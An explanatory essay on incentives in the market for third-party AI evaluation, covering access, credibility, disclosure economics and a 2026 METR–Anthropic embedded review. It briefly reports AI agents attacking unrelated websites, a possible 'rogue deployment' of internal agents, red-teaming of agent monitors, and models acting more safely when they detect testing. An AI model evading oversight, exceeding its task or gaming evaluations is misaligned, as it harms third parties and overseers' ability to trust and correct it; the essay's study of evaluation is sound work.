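# Incentives in the market for third-party AI evaluation

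## What third-party AI evaluation is and who takes part in the market

Third-party AI evaluation is the testing of AI systems and their developers by organisations that neither build nor sell those systems. Most of it concerns frontier AI, the general-purpose models at or near the state of the art, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. Testers check, for instance, whether a model can write working attack code or deceives its users, and whether a company's safeguards hold when someone tries to get round them. Developers already run such tests themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for outsiders to run them too: a developer can miss risks in its own product, and a developer under pressure to release has a motive to judge its own precautions good enough.

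Politicians, researchers and the heads of the leading companies all called for more third-party AI evaluation in 2026. But calling for a test takes little effort, and the people who would gain most from a thorough one usually can't buy it.

AI evaluations differ in who does the testing and on whose terms. In first-party evaluation, the developer (the company that trains a model or substantially extends one) tests its own work. In contracted evaluation, an outside organisation tests under an agreement with the developer that gives it access to something the public cannot see. In independent evaluation, an outside organisation tests without such an agreement, usually on the same product available to every customer. The industry often uses "independent" more loosely, for any evaluator that the developer does not own.

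An evaluator's access is what it may see and use, and access is hard to combine with credibility. A developer's own staff can look at everything, but outsiders have good reason to discount what they publish. An independent tester has no such conflict of interest but often has too little information to judge the risk. Contracted evaluation is an attempt to get both access and credibility, but Brundage and colleagues point out that the developer can then influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

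Testing a model also differs from auditing a company. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation running it, and "verification" for checking one specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training. An audit is more systematic, with a qualified outsider examining a company's activities, records, technology and claims, usually with non-public information, so that others can trust that the claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard. For example, a tester may correctly show that a developer's flagship chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks, but only an examination of the company would reveal a less guarded version of the same model running internally with wider permissions.

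It is not always clear whether an evaluation counts as an audit. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, once posted a note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, to explain that it had not meant to claim it had audited anything. Brundage and colleagues, who include METR staff, now count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first frontier AI audits, but they concede that work of this depth would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards.

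### One evaluation from start to finish

METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 is a good case to follow because the parties disclosed more about it than usual.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading companies so that others could check whether a slowdown was real, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access like an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

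In such cases, the evaluator signs a contract with the developer. METR had already negotiated such agreements for a pilot with four developers earlier in the year, with advice from the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026). Outsiders rarely see these contracts, but Anthropic made some of its terms public. Сизов (2026) lists them in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic cannot veto publication. It can demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut is justified.

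Anthropic does not pay METR. METR says it relies on donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and does not take donations from employees of frontier AI developers. The developers do give it large amounts of free model usage.

The public version of METR's findings, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on November 5. It assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could cut any non-public information from it, a broader right than the October terms suggest. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

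Only Anthropic and METR saw the evidence, so everyone else who might rely on the assessment (legislators, investors, rival developers deciding whether to slow down) has to trust METR's reading of it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows why that reading matters by comparing what Anthropic told the public in August with the private version of the same report. Publicly, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but said it had not reached a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Evaluators would call this an adverse finding, meaning a result that shows a risk or contradicts a developer's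 claim, but a mild one because 1.97 is still below two. No outsider could have made the comparison without access to the private report.

### What each party wants

An outside test can help developers catch faults before they cause incidents, reassure large customers and government agencies, and provide evidence of reasonable care if a case reaches court. But developers also want to protect their trade secrets and release dates, which a thorough test puts at risk.

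Deployers, the organisations that use a developer's model in their own products or work, want assurance they can act on without building their own testing laboratory. Insurers want data good enough to price the risk, and some exclude AI-related harm from their policies altogether because they lack it. Investors want to know whether an accident or a lawsuit could ruin their investment. Each of these groups could in principle pay for evaluation, and Brundage and colleagues expect all of them to benefit from it, but none of them took part when METR and Anthropic settled their terms.

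Governments want to know what the most capable models can do, and increasingly want someone other than the developer to confirm it. By October 2026 nearly 30 countries had backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), and California now has a law setting standards for private verification bodies. In a spring 2026 survey, about three out of four Californians said government should require testing of advanced models, but members of the public don't sign contracts with evaluators and cannot order tests.

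Evaluators want money, influence over how developers behave and, above all, continued access. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the same reporter that evaluators had admitted to her that they have to be careful because they want the company to let them back in.

### Three economic terms

Economists have identified reasons why a market can supply too little of something people value, and three of them apply to AI evaluation.

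An externality is a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction that its price does not reflect. In 2026, according to Lost Coast Outpost, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability. The owners of those sites had no part in the tests, and the price of an AI subscription does not include their losses. A good evaluation that prevents such an attack also creates an externality, because the site owners it protects pay nothing towards it.

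A public good is something that many people can use at once without paying, so too few pay for it. One example is Hawk, METR's software platform for running evaluations on a very large scale. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes Hawk's release as open-source software for others to use, including at least one government unit. Each new user leaves the software just as available to everyone else. Donors covered the cost. A firm that had to earn the money back would have struggled to charge for software its competitors could copy freely.

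An AI evaluation can be a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. Suppose an evaluator reports that in three weeks of testing it found no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may not have looked hard enough. The buyer cannot tell which from the report, and a year without such attacks would not settle the matter, since attackers may not have tried. Even the evaluator can be in doubt, because a model may act differently depending on who it believes it is talking to. Krywko reports that a model's behaviour changed when researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, varied that person's identity but kept the task the same. The effect was small on average, but the model's answers tended to be more cautious with apparent employees of AI companies.

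### Who supplies evaluations

The best-known suppliers are non-profits, and their funding has grown quickly. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked donors for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in the coming year. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to its *Updates*. Its website lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, plus leaders and a policy team. Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks and tracks the industry, received $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, the largest recent gift listed on Epoch AI's *Funders* page. Other non-profit suppliers include Transluce and SecureBio, which works on biological risks and also does evaluations for Anthropic.

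The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations including METR and Transluce, campaigns for standards of independence. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many of the twelve share board members, former employers and funders, and that much of the money comes from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic AI risk. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, also reports attacks on some evaluators for these ties. The objection has some force, because an evaluator that refuses developers' money can still depend on a small circle of donors who may share one view of which risks deserve attention.

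In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced a commercial deal much larger than these sums. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each partner expects to invest at least $1 billion in this capacity over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each. These figures are planned investment in capacity, not fees for finished evaluations. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

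Governments test models and pay others to help. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. According to Founders Pledge, a charity adviser, the European AI Office became the first regulator with binding enforcement powers over frontier AI on August 2, 2026. The British institute also helps fund METR, and the European office buys technical assistance from METR. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four ways to develop new tests: a government does it alone, a government hires contractors, a third party works on a grant, or the AI company does it itself.

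Skilled evaluators may be scarcer than funding. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because it cannot audit work it does not understand. By that standard, a non-profit with 25 technical staff cannot fully audit even one large developer.

### How deep an evaluation goes

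Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for rating how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, a small team spends weeks on one system, queries several versions of it, reads a limited set of internal documents and relies largely on the company's statements for the rest. Level 2 takes months and adds partial views of the system's internals, interviews across departments and the company's unredacted safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Level 3 lasts several years and requires full access to all models, authority to examine anything, and payment from a source other than the company. Level 4 adds checks on the computing hardware, so that auditors would detect even deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues estimate that level 1 costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million a year.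 They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as the next goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they thought level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible.

Actual practice fell well short of this. When the same authors surveyed the field in December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access. Like ordinary users, they could send a model prompts and read its answers, but could not inspect its internal workings. Assessments covered a single point in time and mostly concerned models, with little attention to how companies made decisions. Developers sometimes did not even name the evaluators they had used. Until recently, outsiders also often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

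A few evaluators gained much more access to AI companies in 2026. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models and explained how they used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. Tests of released products could not have supported either part of this conclusion. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and in October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses.

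Reviews of companies' own risk reports have also become routine. For one such review, METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR's evidence for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) included five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Employee-like access goes further and comes close to what level 2 requires.

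These gains are limited. METR lists eight single-company evaluations and reviews for 2026, six of Anthropic and two of OpenAI. Google and Meta took part only in the joint pilot. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding such work, and in both cases the developer decides whom to admit. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.

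## Why a developer may decline or narrow an outside evaluation

Since the developer decides whom to admit, the amount of outside evaluation depends largely on whether agreeing to it pays. Suppose an evaluator offers to test a new model before its release. On average, the developer can expect to gain

s·p·q·H + R

and to pay

C + D + p·q·A.

The table explains each term and gives it an invented value.

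| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model has a serious flaw the developer has missed | 0.1 |
| q | Chance that the test finds the flaw | 0.5 |
| H | Harm averted by finding and fixing the flaw | $1 billion |
| s | Share of that harm the developer would have borne itself | 0.1 |
| R | Gain from extra sales thanks to a credible result | $0 |
| C | Fees and staff time | $1 million |
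| D | Cost of delaying the release | $6 million |
| A | Cost to the developer of an adverse finding, such as bad press | $20 million |

With these numbers, the test has a 5% chance of finding a flaw (0.1 × 0.5) and averts $50 million of harm on average. The developer would have borne only a tenth of that harm, so it gains $5 million. The test costs the developer $8 million: $1 million in fees and staff time, $6 million from delay, and $1 million in expected losses from a 5% chance of a $20 million adverse finding. A developer that cares only about money would decline the test, although society would be $42 million better off after these costs.

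The developer would agree if s rose to 0.16, because 16% of $50 million is $8 million. It would also agree if a good result brought in $3 million of extra sales, or if the delay cost $3 million instead of $6 million.

A developer can also agree to a smaller test. Suppose it offers a quick check of the finished model, which costs $0.5 million in fees and $1 million in delay but has only a 20% chance of finding the flaw. The developer's gain falls to $2 million and its costs to $1.9 million, so it still comes out slightly ahead, but the harm averted falls from $50 million to $20 million. Because evaluation is a credence good, customers may not be able to tell the quick check from the thorough test, in which case both will have the same effect on sales.

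Outsiders do not know the values of most of these terms, so the calculation mainly shows whether each one makes the developer more or less likely to agree to an outside evaluation. It also assumes that the developer fixes every flaw it learns about and cares only about profit.

### What the developer stands to gain

Much of the harm from a flawed model can be an externality, and that harm could be very large. A swarm of OpenAI's agents did minor damage by attacking systems unrelated to their task. After this incident, Amodei (2026) worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most of that loss would fall on the owners of the machines and the people who rely on them. How much of it the developer bore would depend on courts, legislators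 and customers.

The share s also affects how good a test the developer wants. Each flaw found saves the developer s·H and costs it A, which in the example means $100 million against $20 million. A sharper test is therefore worth more to it, and one that caught 88% of flaws would pay for itself without any extra sales. If s fell below 0.02, each discovery would cost the developer more than it saved, and it would do best with a test that found nothing. (A can include a legal cost too, since a company that knew about a flaw may be easier to sue.)

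In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks people underestimate the rewards for responsible behaviour. He says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice, and customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is describing the company he runs, gives no figures, and does not say how often the practice was outside evaluation.

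In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, dealt with better ways of using human feedback in training, which also makes chatbots more helpful to paying users. Only 11% dealt with safety evaluations, and none with the risks of AI systems interacting with one another. The counts are only a rough guide, because companies do not publish everything and few people were running large groups of AI agents in 2022, but they fit the idea that companies do safety work more readily when it also improves the product.

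### Release dates and rivals

Delay may well be the largest cost. If a model brings in $1 billion a year, the $6 million in the example is a little over two days of sales. A developer that releases late may still make those sales later, but it loses them if customers go to a rival in the meantime, so the size of D depends on what rivals do.

Suppose two developers face the same choice, and $5 million of the $6 million delay cost is profit lost to a rival that releases first. (These numbers are invented too.) If both test, neither loses customers to the other, and each gains $5 million at a cost of $3 million. If only one tests, it loses $3 million and its rival gains $5 million. Each developer therefore does better by skipping the test, whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both skip the test and gain nothing, though each would have come out $2 million ahead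 if both had tested.

The more a developer could earn from being first, the more it loses if an outside evaluation delays it. A rule that also bound its competitors would solve this problem. That may be why Amodei, who writes of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", called on governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. He also wants companies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, but notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees about the race but points out that Anthropic is winning it. At the time, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

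*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get little time, limited access and limited information, which can make their tests less rigorous. Competition is a likely cause of the short time, but a shortage of staff to support the evaluators could also cause it.

One test is also not enough. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, the software around it or the way people use it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. A developer that wants an up-to-date result therefore incurs C repeatedly, and D as well if each new release has to wait.

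Developers do sometimes accept delay. According to Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that, to improve safety, they had slowed down reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. They did so after a series of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved, when another could have been especially damaging to them.

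### Fees, secrets and security

The price of the test itself is unlikely to deter a large company. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic audit costs at most about $600,000, less than the $1 million in the example. The demands on staff can be modest too. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff over more than eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Fully repeating a developer's own tests, however, takes a lot of time and computing power, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), in which the industry body describes its member companies' practices.

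Companies may limit an evaluation because they worry about what outsiders might learn. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Assessors should show that they can handle privileged access before they receive it. Even documents about safeguards are sensitive, because the details could help someone bypass those safeguards.

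These concerns also appear outside the industry. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a US government report, lists the exposure of trade secrets and of controls against misuse among the risks of outside access. Anthropic gives similar reasons for sharing some information with evaluators without publishing it. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

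C can include the expected cost of a leak, which has no separate term in the formula. If, to use invented numbers again, access carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak that cost the developer $5 billion, C would rise by $5 million and the total cost would rise from $8 million to $13 million. Even a remote chance of losing valuable secrets can therefore outweigh the fee.

Other industries have found ways to manage this risk. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers, who try to break into a company's systems at its request. They suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise documents that are too sensitive to share.

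Evaluators also have secrets to protect. If a developer sees the test questions, it could train its model on them, and the score would then mean little. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that a workable arrangement has to protect both sides. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments, which can in principle keep the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. That would help with tests of a model's answers, but less with an audit of a company, where the auditor has to read documents and question staff.

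Until such methods are common, developers will often protect their secrets by limiting access, which makes a test less likely to find anything. For instance, an evaluator with only black-box access cannot retrain a model slightly to see whether it has hidden abilities. Apollo Research (2026) adds that some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave more safely as a result. It wants evaluators to have access to models' internals because a deceptive model could look harmless in the test and act differently after release. Limiting access also makes the test less worthwhile for the developer. If restrictions halve q in the example to 0.25, society's gain falls to $25 million and the developer's to $2.5 million, while fees and delay stay the same.

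### Who decides the scope and timing

The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessors can check a developer's own tests, apply their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. Developers may bring them in "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". For a model far from any dangerous threshold, a targeted check of the developer's work may be enough.

There are good reasons to let developers decline or narrow an outside evaluation. Few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, according to the Forum, and the quality of their methods varies. No technical standards exist for testing frontier capabilities, so one assessor's results are hard to compare with another's. Because experts are scarce, it makes sense to send them to the models most likely to be dangerous.

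But the developer normally judges how close a model is to a threshold, and outsiders may judge it differently, as METR did in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If developers relax scrutiny of models they place below a threshold, they may not notice when they have placed one wrongly.

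The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues note that it does not specify what this means in practice.

### The offers of autumn 2026

Many leaders of AI developers asked for more outside evaluation in September 2026, which is odd if developers so often lose more from it than they gain. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators who would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft joined the call for embedded evaluators, according to AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which also set terms for independence and publication.

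Some of this had begun earlier. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Those talks grew out of a July essay by Hassabis and predated that month's alarm about AI safety. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's work at Anthropic started on August 12, also before Amodei's essay.

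Anthropic has done the most to carry out its promise. In October, it said it was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Of the other developers, only OpenAI appears on METR's list of single-company evaluations for 2026, though other evaluators may have done work that METR doesn't list.

None of these offers binds a company for long, because a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it. This applies even to the access that *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) calls "permanent". Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors answer to a regulator with legal powers, and METR has no such powers. The White House did not seem eager to provide them. An official told Curi that if companies found the situation so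 dire, they had every right and ability to "throttle their models" themselves. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, objected that voluntary disclosure depends on the companies' goodwill.

Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies jointly pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum had been more guarded in 2025, when it wrote of outside assessments "where appropriate". That wording lets a developer decide that a particular test is not worth the effort.

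The calculation can explain much of this. Embedded evaluators can study a company while it keeps working, so D may be close to zero. METR's review of the mid-July models came out on November 5, too late to delay them. Anthropic's right to remove confidential information limits how much a published finding can harm the company. And after a string of incidents, a credible outsider's approval was probably worth more than usual, especially to a company about to sell shares.

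Profit may not fully explain these decisions. Amodei says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and the company let METR publish a partial disagreement. Delaney and colleagues accepted that the values of leaders and employees could lead companies to do more safety research than their commercial incentives would suggest. They left values out of their analysis because it was unclear how values would affect particular decisions, and because companies might become more driven by profit as the stakes grew. A developer that let an outside evaluator delay an important release while a rival went ahead would provide better evidence that values affect these decisions.

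### What access can prove

Even an evaluator with generous access may not be able to reach firm conclusions. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published later in September by the Washington think tank Brookings, asked how to make evaluation results useful now that companies had promised to let evaluators in. In the formula, access matters only if it raises q, which also requires the evaluator to have a reliable way to turn what it sees into a finding.

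Cotra argues that such methods do not yet exist for the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies do not make standardised claims about this risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. They do report scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the model to do well on those tests. She considers it premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing".

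METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows that results can be hard to interpret even when the evaluator has unusually deep access. METR's main estimate was that scores on Anthropic's capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but according to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of it.

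Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence, because the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements that outsiders cannot check. But publishing evidence makes an adverse finding harder for a developer to contain, and it may give rivals the kind of information that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

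## Why results go unpublished, and what reputation can do about it

Companies might publish their evaluation results even if no law required it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981, and Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) explain it plainly in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*. The argument assumes that outsiders can verify a published result and that publishing costs little. Customers cannot tell apart the companies that don't publish, so they assume each is of average quality for that group. The best companies in the group can then gain by publishing, and when they do, the average quality of the rest falls.

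Suppose five developers have safety scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and customers know the five scores but not which developer has which. If everyone stays silent, customers value each developer at 50, so the developers with 70 and 90 publish. The other three average 30, so the one with 50 publishes too. The last two average 20, so the one with 30 publishes. Only the developer with 10 is still silent, so customers can infer its score. Economists call this unravelling.

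If AI customers reasoned this way, reputation would raise R, the extra sales from a credible result. The developer in the earlier example needed only $3 million of extra sales to agree to a thorough test.

Jin and colleagues tested the argument on 422 people in a laboratory. A sender received a secret number and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed it. Senders could not lie. They earned more when the guess was high, while receivers earned more when it was accurate. In theory, receivers should assume the lowest possible number whenever a sender stays silent. In practice, they guessed too high, so senders did not always disclose. Over 45 rounds, behaviour approached the theory only among receivers who learned the true number after every round. Statistics on how often senders disclosed each number did not have this effect.

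AI customers rarely get such feedback. A bank that licenses a model may never learn what the developer's unpublished tests showed. Professional buyers may be more suspicious than people in an experiment, but Jin and colleagues cite similar evidence from real markets. Film studios tend to withhold their weaker films from critics before release, and audiences do not seem to fully account for this.

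### Outsiders do not know which tests took place

Customers can read a company's silence as a bad sign only if they know it has a result to publish. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that unravelling can stop when customers are unsure what the company knows.

Suppose developers' true scores range evenly from 0 to 100, half of the developers have never run a certain test, and customers cannot tell which half. The untested developers average 50, so a developer that scored 20 can pass for one of them by not publishing. Customers who reason correctly will value every silent developer at about 41, the average of the untested developers and those withholding a low score. Any tested developer that scored below 41 therefore does better by staying silent. If only a tenth of developers had skipped the test, that cut-off would be 24.

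A developer can also decline to test for a worrying ability and then honestly say it has no bad result. Jin and colleagues mention a 1985 paper by Matthews and Postlewaite in which sellers similarly avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can demand it later.

Public notice of each test would help customers distinguish an untested developer from one that was tested but did not disclose the results. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, consider an arrangement in which evaluators announce the purpose and dates of their work but keep the findings private. They warn, however, that customers might take the announcement as a sign that all was well. This seems a real danger, since the receivers in the experiment were too trusting of silence.

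### Results are hard to compare

If each developer publishes a different test, customers cannot rank the developers, and a missing result looks normal. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime. A careful buyer would wonder which comparisons the salesman left out. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, found that the AI industry had not settled on norms for transparency, so someone buying AI may not know which comparisons to expect.

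Two scores on the same test may not be comparable either. If one developer reports a score without safeguards and another reports a score with them, a customer learns little about which model is safer. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies test for dangerous abilities before adding safeguards, test again afterwards to see whether the safeguards work, and report both results.

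*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for the context readers need. An audit card would state who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed their work. It would also justify the main choices and state the assumptions behind them and the limits of the findings.

To find out how much of this was already public, they examined 20 reports from developers and outside evaluators, dated 2023 to 2025. Each report scored 0 on an item if it gave no information, 1 if it gave a little and 2 if it was thorough. The average score was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 1.15 for how they tested it, 0.35 for access, and 0.15 for how auditors were selected and paid. Only three reports, all from developers, included any information on the selection and payment of auditors. The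 seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes all scored 0 on that item.

These scores measure only how much a report discloses, so a poor evaluation can score well if its authors describe it fully. But if even independent evaluators leave out how they came to do the work, readers cannot easily judge whose results to trust.

### Developers choose what evaluators know about

A developer often knows better than its evaluator what is worth measuring. In *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents*, Wang, Jordan and colleagues (2024) ask when a developer would volunteer a measure that the evaluator does not know exists. In their model, a client pays a contractor for jobs, and only the contractor knows what each job costs to do.

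Suppose the client offers $3 a job. The contractor turns down hard jobs, which would cost it $7 or $8. If the contractor reveals a measure that identifies the hard jobs, the client may offer $8 for them, and the contractor makes $1 on each job that costs $7. Now suppose the client offers $8 for every job, although some cost only $2. A measure that identified these easy jobs would let the client cut their price to $2, so the contractor keeps it secret. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that contractors prefer to reveal measures that identify the hardest jobs and conceal those that identify the easiest. Sometimes contractors do best by revealing a measure with random noise added, which can also benefit the client.

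By analogy, a developer might readily tell an evaluator how many people attack its safeguards each day, because that would excuse some failures, but it would be less willing to share a measure showing that it had passed an easy test. The analogy is loose, because the client in the model sets the price and can verify any measure it knows about, whereas AI evaluators have much less power over developers. Wang and colleagues applied the theory to Uber and Lyft prices, and nobody knows how well it fits AI companies.

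### Publishing a warning can help a rival

Even a small cost of publishing keeps some developers silent. If scores again range evenly from 0 to 100, every developer has run the test, and publishing costs as much as 10 points of quality, then developers scoring below 20 do not publish. Customers also do not know how large the cost is for each developer, so they cannot tell whether a silent one is protecting a trade secret or hiding a bad result. This uncertainty can favour concealment, but according to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), it can also lead developers to disclose bad news systematically.

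Some findings are risky to publish because they are both alarming and impressive. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The disclosure helped defenders prepare, but it also showed rivals what Anthropic could build. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has evidence of a danger and must decide whether to publish it. Publishing lets others protect themselves, which also benefits the laboratory. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced laboratories, so a rival may conclude from the warning that it is falling behind and speed up. An advanced laboratory has more reason to stay silent because it has a bigger lead to lose.

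Here is an example with invented numbers. Of the laboratories with such evidence, 60% are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks it is at least 50% likely to be facing an advanced one. Publishing a warning is worth 2 to any laboratory. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 2 and a less advanced one loses 1. The cost of preparing the warning is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 6. In equilibrium, advanced laboratories publish 17% of the time and less advanced ones 25%, and the rival speeds up after half of all warnings.

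Suppose a government subsidises warnings, so that each is worth 3 instead of 2. The publication rates rise to 25% and 38%, but the rival speeds up after three-quarters of warnings. The subsidy therefore increases racing as well as the number of warnings.

Ding also proves that if a laboratory gains from warnings only because they make accidents less likely, the warnings it chooses to publish reduce the risk of an accident even after rivals react. A large enough subsidy can reverse this result. A confidential reporting channel alongside public warnings could make rivals less likely to speed up after each public warning.

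The theory considers a single rival developer, and the size of the effect in practice is unknown. Ding acknowledges that public records do not show whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's plans. There is better evidence for the broader claim that developers react to news of each other's progress. OpenAI, for example, has said it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

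### Publishing only the best score

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, shows how much a company can gain by choosing which results to publish. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site uses the votes to score each model. The scores measure what users like, not safety, but the statistical effect of publishing selectively would be the same for a safety test.

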